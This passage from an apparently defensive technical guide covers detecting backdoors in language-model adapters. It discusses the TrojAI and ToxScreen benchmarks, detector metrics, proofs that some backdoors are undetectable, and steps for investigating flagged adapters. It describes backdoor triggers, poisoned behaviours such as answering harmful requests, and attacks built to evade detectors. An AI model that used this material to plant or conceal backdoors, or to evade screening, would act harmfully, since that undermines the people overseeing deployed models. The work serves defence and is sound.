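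To compare detectors, the firm should therefore look at the true positive rate at a false positive rate it can tolerate. This takes more clean test models than AUC seems to need. With 12 clean models, a single false alarm gives a false positive rate of 8.3%, so the firm can't measure detection at 5% or 1%. The firm should also report both rates at the threshold it froze in advance, because that is the threshold it will use.

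IARPA's TrojAI programme first scored detectors with cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Reese and colleagues report that teams then spent considerable time adjusting their stated probabilities, partly by avoiding extreme values. The programme therefore switched to AUC, which made it easier to compare how well detectors separated compromised models from clean ones but doesn't show how a detector would perform at any particular threshold.

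### Lessons from TrojAI

TrojAI produced the largest collection of test models, 19,264 in all, about half of them backdoored. It divided most of the collection into rounds, each with its own task and its own training, test and holdout models. Teams received only the training models. They submitted their detectors as software, which the U.S. standards institute NIST ran on the hidden test models without a network connection.

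A team could submit roughly every 12 hours and see its score on the test models each time, so it could tune its detector to those models without seeing them. NIST kept the holdout models to check for this. In the round that Reese and colleagues examined, many detectors did better on the training models than on the hidden ones, but not much better on the test models than on the holdout models. Those teams had overfitted to the training models but apparently not to the test models.

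Detectors found a new round of models harder. One team's detector did well on the third round of image classifiers but poorly on the second and fourth, although all three rounds involved the same kind of task. Some teams' later detectors worked on more rounds. A separate analysis found that many detectors tolerated changes in architecture and source dataset but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the number of epochs and the characteristics of the trigger. This is a good reason to hold out training recipes as well as attack types when testing a detector.

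The programme also tested weaker backdoors, whose triggers work only some of the time. Among question-answering models, the median fall in AUC was less than five percentage points. For large language models, however, the best detectors from four teams had an AUC of 100% on a 12-model test set, but their results varied widely on 12 models with weaker backdoors, and the worst did little better than guessing. Such small sets can't give precise figures. If six of the first 12 models were clean, for example, a threshold that produced no false alarms on them could still have a true false-alarm rate of 39%.

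The firm can borrow TrojAI's procedure more easily than its models. Only 194 of the 19,264 models are large language models, and these are useful for testing the firm's detector only if they share the firm's base model. The programme also trained models from scratch where it could, because fine-tuned models made weight analysis considerably easier. Results on the models trained from scratch may therefore understate how well a detector works on LoRA adapters, which all start from a common base.

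### Lessons from ToxScreen

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, released roughly 800 backdoored language models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Depending on the model, the backdoor makes it answer harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, adopt a negative tone, or disparage a particular person. The triggers range from the token "pls" to a style of slang. For the disparaging models, the trigger is a prompt about the person.

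ToxScreen includes a clean control for each configuration, trained on the same ordinary examples without the poisoned ones, so it provides the twins for the firm's test. As with near copies, the firm should keep each backdoored model and its control in the same part of the data. It should also report results separately for the 1%, 5% and 10% poisoning rates, because most of the models are at 10%, which may be the easiest to detect.

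Hughes and colleagues use the collection to measure whether a defender can recover the trigger. They didn't build it to test one-class detectors, and they regard access to a trusted clean model as unrealistic. Their objection is strong for an auditor examining a company's newest large model, which has few or no comparable models, but weaker for a hub with thousands of adapters for the same base model. The hub still has to establish that its reference adapters are clean.

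Their results also show how hard it can be to confirm a suspicion. Three methods that search for a trigger by following the model's gradients never recovered the planted one. They found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that make the model misbehave in general. A simpler method tried about 24,000 random tokens and ranked them by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. It found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but only after Hughes and colleagues had added the trigger to the list, which a defender who doesn't know it can't do.

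### One-class and two-class detectors compared

The most direct comparison, between the two versions of MNTD, favours two-class training. Xu and colleagues also tested both versions on a backdoor that the two-class version hadn't seen in training and that stays dormant until the user fine-tunes the model. Both versions detected it with an AUC of about 99% on handwritten digits, but on CIFAR-10 the one-class version scored 50% or below and the two-class version scored 93%.

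However, the one-class version may have failed because it used poorly chosen queries, so the result is stronger evidence against that design than against one-class detection in general.

BARBIE's tests, in which Zhang and colleagues used the two-class MNTD as a baseline, suggest the opposite. On handwritten digits with a patch trigger, BARBIE caught all the backdoored models with a 2.3% false positive rate, while MNTD caught 62% of them with a 38% false positive rate. Across the main tests, MNTD's reported false positive rate ranged from 5% to 79%.

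Those figures are hard to interpret because MNTD's two rates nearly always add up to about 100%. This may be a reporting error, or the rule may have flagged the higher-scoring half of a test set with equal numbers of clean and backdoored models. If it did, MNTD separated the two groups poorly. Xu and colleagues report an AUC of 99.77% for a similar test, and a detector with that AUC would have put nearly all the backdoored models in the higher-scoring half.

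Zhang and colleagues trained MNTD on 512 clean and 512 backdoored shadow models, a quarter of the original number. The smaller number probably doesn't fully explain their results, because Xu and colleagues got good results with 128 of each. The two studies used different networks, and MNTD may work less well on larger ones.

The comparison also favoured BARBIE in some ways. BARBIE uses a model's internal activity, while MNTD uses only the model's outputs for ten queries. BARBIE's reference models came from the same pool of 200 as the clean test models, so there was no mismatch between the two. If Zhang and colleagues looked at detection rates when they chose BARBIE's widening factors, BARBIE was partly two-class as well.

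Other evidence is equally mixed. The two-class detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues made no errors on familiar kinds of trigger, but the one by Huster and colleagues performed close to chance when both the triggers and the kinds of model changed.

To settle the question, researchers would have to fit both detectors on the same features and clean models, test them on attack types absent from both detectors' fitting data, and compare detection at the same false positive rate. The firm can run this experiment on its own 20 features. It would add adapters with two types of planted backdoor to the fitting data of a simple two-class classifier and test both detectors on the other four types.

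Reese and colleagues found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from a single team, but stacking detectors helped less consistently on the holdout models.

### Attackers who know the detector

All these tests use backdoors whose makers weren't trying to evade the firm's detector. An attacker who knows which features the firm measures can train a backdoored model to resemble clean ones on those features, as Xu and colleagues showed with MNTD.

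BARBIE withstood two attacks designed to evade it but did less well when Zhang and colleagues tried it on image encoders trained without labels. It caught 98% to 99% of the encoders compromised by an ordinary attack and 74% to 86% of those compromised by one designed to be less conspicuous, with about 6% false positives.

A detector that catches a few evasive attacks may still miss a better one. The firm can make evasion harder by keeping its reference models, exact features and threshold private. It should also not show scores to people who upload adapters, since an attacker could upload many versions and keep the one with the lowest score.

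### What the impossibility results prove

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. Its two main results cover different kinds of inspector.

If secure digital signatures exist, the trainer of any classifier can add a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect by querying the model. Even with query access to both the original and backdoored versions, such an algorithm can't find a single input on which they differ. This result doesn't cover an inspector who can read the weights.

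For certain simple models, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect, even given the complete model and its training data. The trainer follows the normal procedure but secretly chooses the numbers that are supposed to be random. The proof covers models built on random Fourier features and some networks with one layer of random hidden units. It assumes that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution, as researchers believe.

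The second result implies that if a one-class detector flags 5% of honestly trained models of this kind, it will flag about 5% of the backdoored ones too. More reference models or better features wouldn't help any detector that runs in a practical amount of time. But Goldwasser and colleagues don't prove this for ordinary deep networks or LoRA adapters, where training adjusts the weights instead of leaving most of them random. The proof also doesn't imply that typical backdoors are undetectable, and the experiments described above show that many can be detected.

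In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) treat detection as a statistical test of whether a model was trained on clean data or on data that an attacker altered. They prove that no detector can work universally, without any knowledge of the attacker, unless the number of possible data values is very small.

A traffic-sign network that reads a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign is backdoored if the square is supposed to mean nothing, but correct in a country where a yellow square marks a speed limit. An inspector can't tell which case applies without knowing something about the intended task or the attack. Tasks with only a few possible inputs are an exception, because a modest clean sample could cover every input.

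This theorem holds even with unlimited computing power, but it rules out only universal detection. Pichler and colleagues conclude that a working detector must take the attacker into account, explicitly or implicitly. A one-class detector does so implicitly, because it relies on a backdoor moving the chosen features further than ordinary training does.

### What a flag and a pass justify

A flag means an adapter is unusual compared with the firm's references, on the features the firm measured. That justifies investigating the adapter and keeping it out of use in the meantime, but not accusing the publisher, especially when most flags are probably false.

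A pass lowers the chance that an adapter is compromised only if the detector can catch the attack. Suppose that 1% of candidate adapters are compromised and that the detector catches 80% of them, with a 5% false positive rate. A pass then lowers the chance that an adapter is compromised from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 470. But if the detector flags adapters with a particular attack only as often as it flags clean ones, the chance stays at 1 in 100. The firm should therefore record a pass as "not unusual on these features" and keep any safeguards it would have used without the detector.

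The firm can examine a flagged adapter in stages, starting with the cheapest:

1. *Look for a harmless cause.* The firm checks which features caused the flag and whether the adapter's rank, task or training length would explain them. If the publisher supplies the recipe and data, the firm can remove anything suspicious from the data, train its own adapters in the same way, and see whether they score equally high.
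2. *Test general behaviour.* Some of the poisoned models in ToxScreen had unusual results on a test of truthfulness, and Hughes and colleagues found that poisoning can make a model easier to jailbreak in general. The firm can run the same tests on the flagged adapter and on several clean ones. A large difference is a further reason for suspicion even if nobody finds a trigger.
3. *Try possible triggers.* If the firm knows which behaviour it fears, it can try a list of words and count how often each produces that behaviour. Trying 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million responses, which may be affordable for a few adapters. There are already 576 million ordered pairs of those tokens, so a longer phrase is out of reach unless the firm can guess it.
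4. *Run trigger inversion.* Because inversion can also find natural weaknesses or general jailbreaks, the firm should try any trigger it recovers on clean adapters for the same base model. If the trigger works on them too, it probably isn't specific to the flagged adapter.

If a trigger reliably produces harmful behaviour in the flagged adapter but not in comparable clean ones, that is strong evidence of a backdoor. Failing to find such a trigger is much weaker evidence that the adapter is clean.

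If the adapter remains suspicious, the firm can discard it, train a replacement on trusted data, or use it only with input monitoring. Trying to remove the backdoor is less reliable. TrojAI scored each removal method by multiplying the share of the backdoor's effect it eliminated by the share of ordinary performance it preserved. One method scored 0.97 out of 1 on image classifiers, but the best score on a round of language models was 0.52. Reese and colleagues warn that a treated model may still contain part of the backdoor. A firm that treats an adapter should therefore test it again before using it, though a lower anomaly score doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone.
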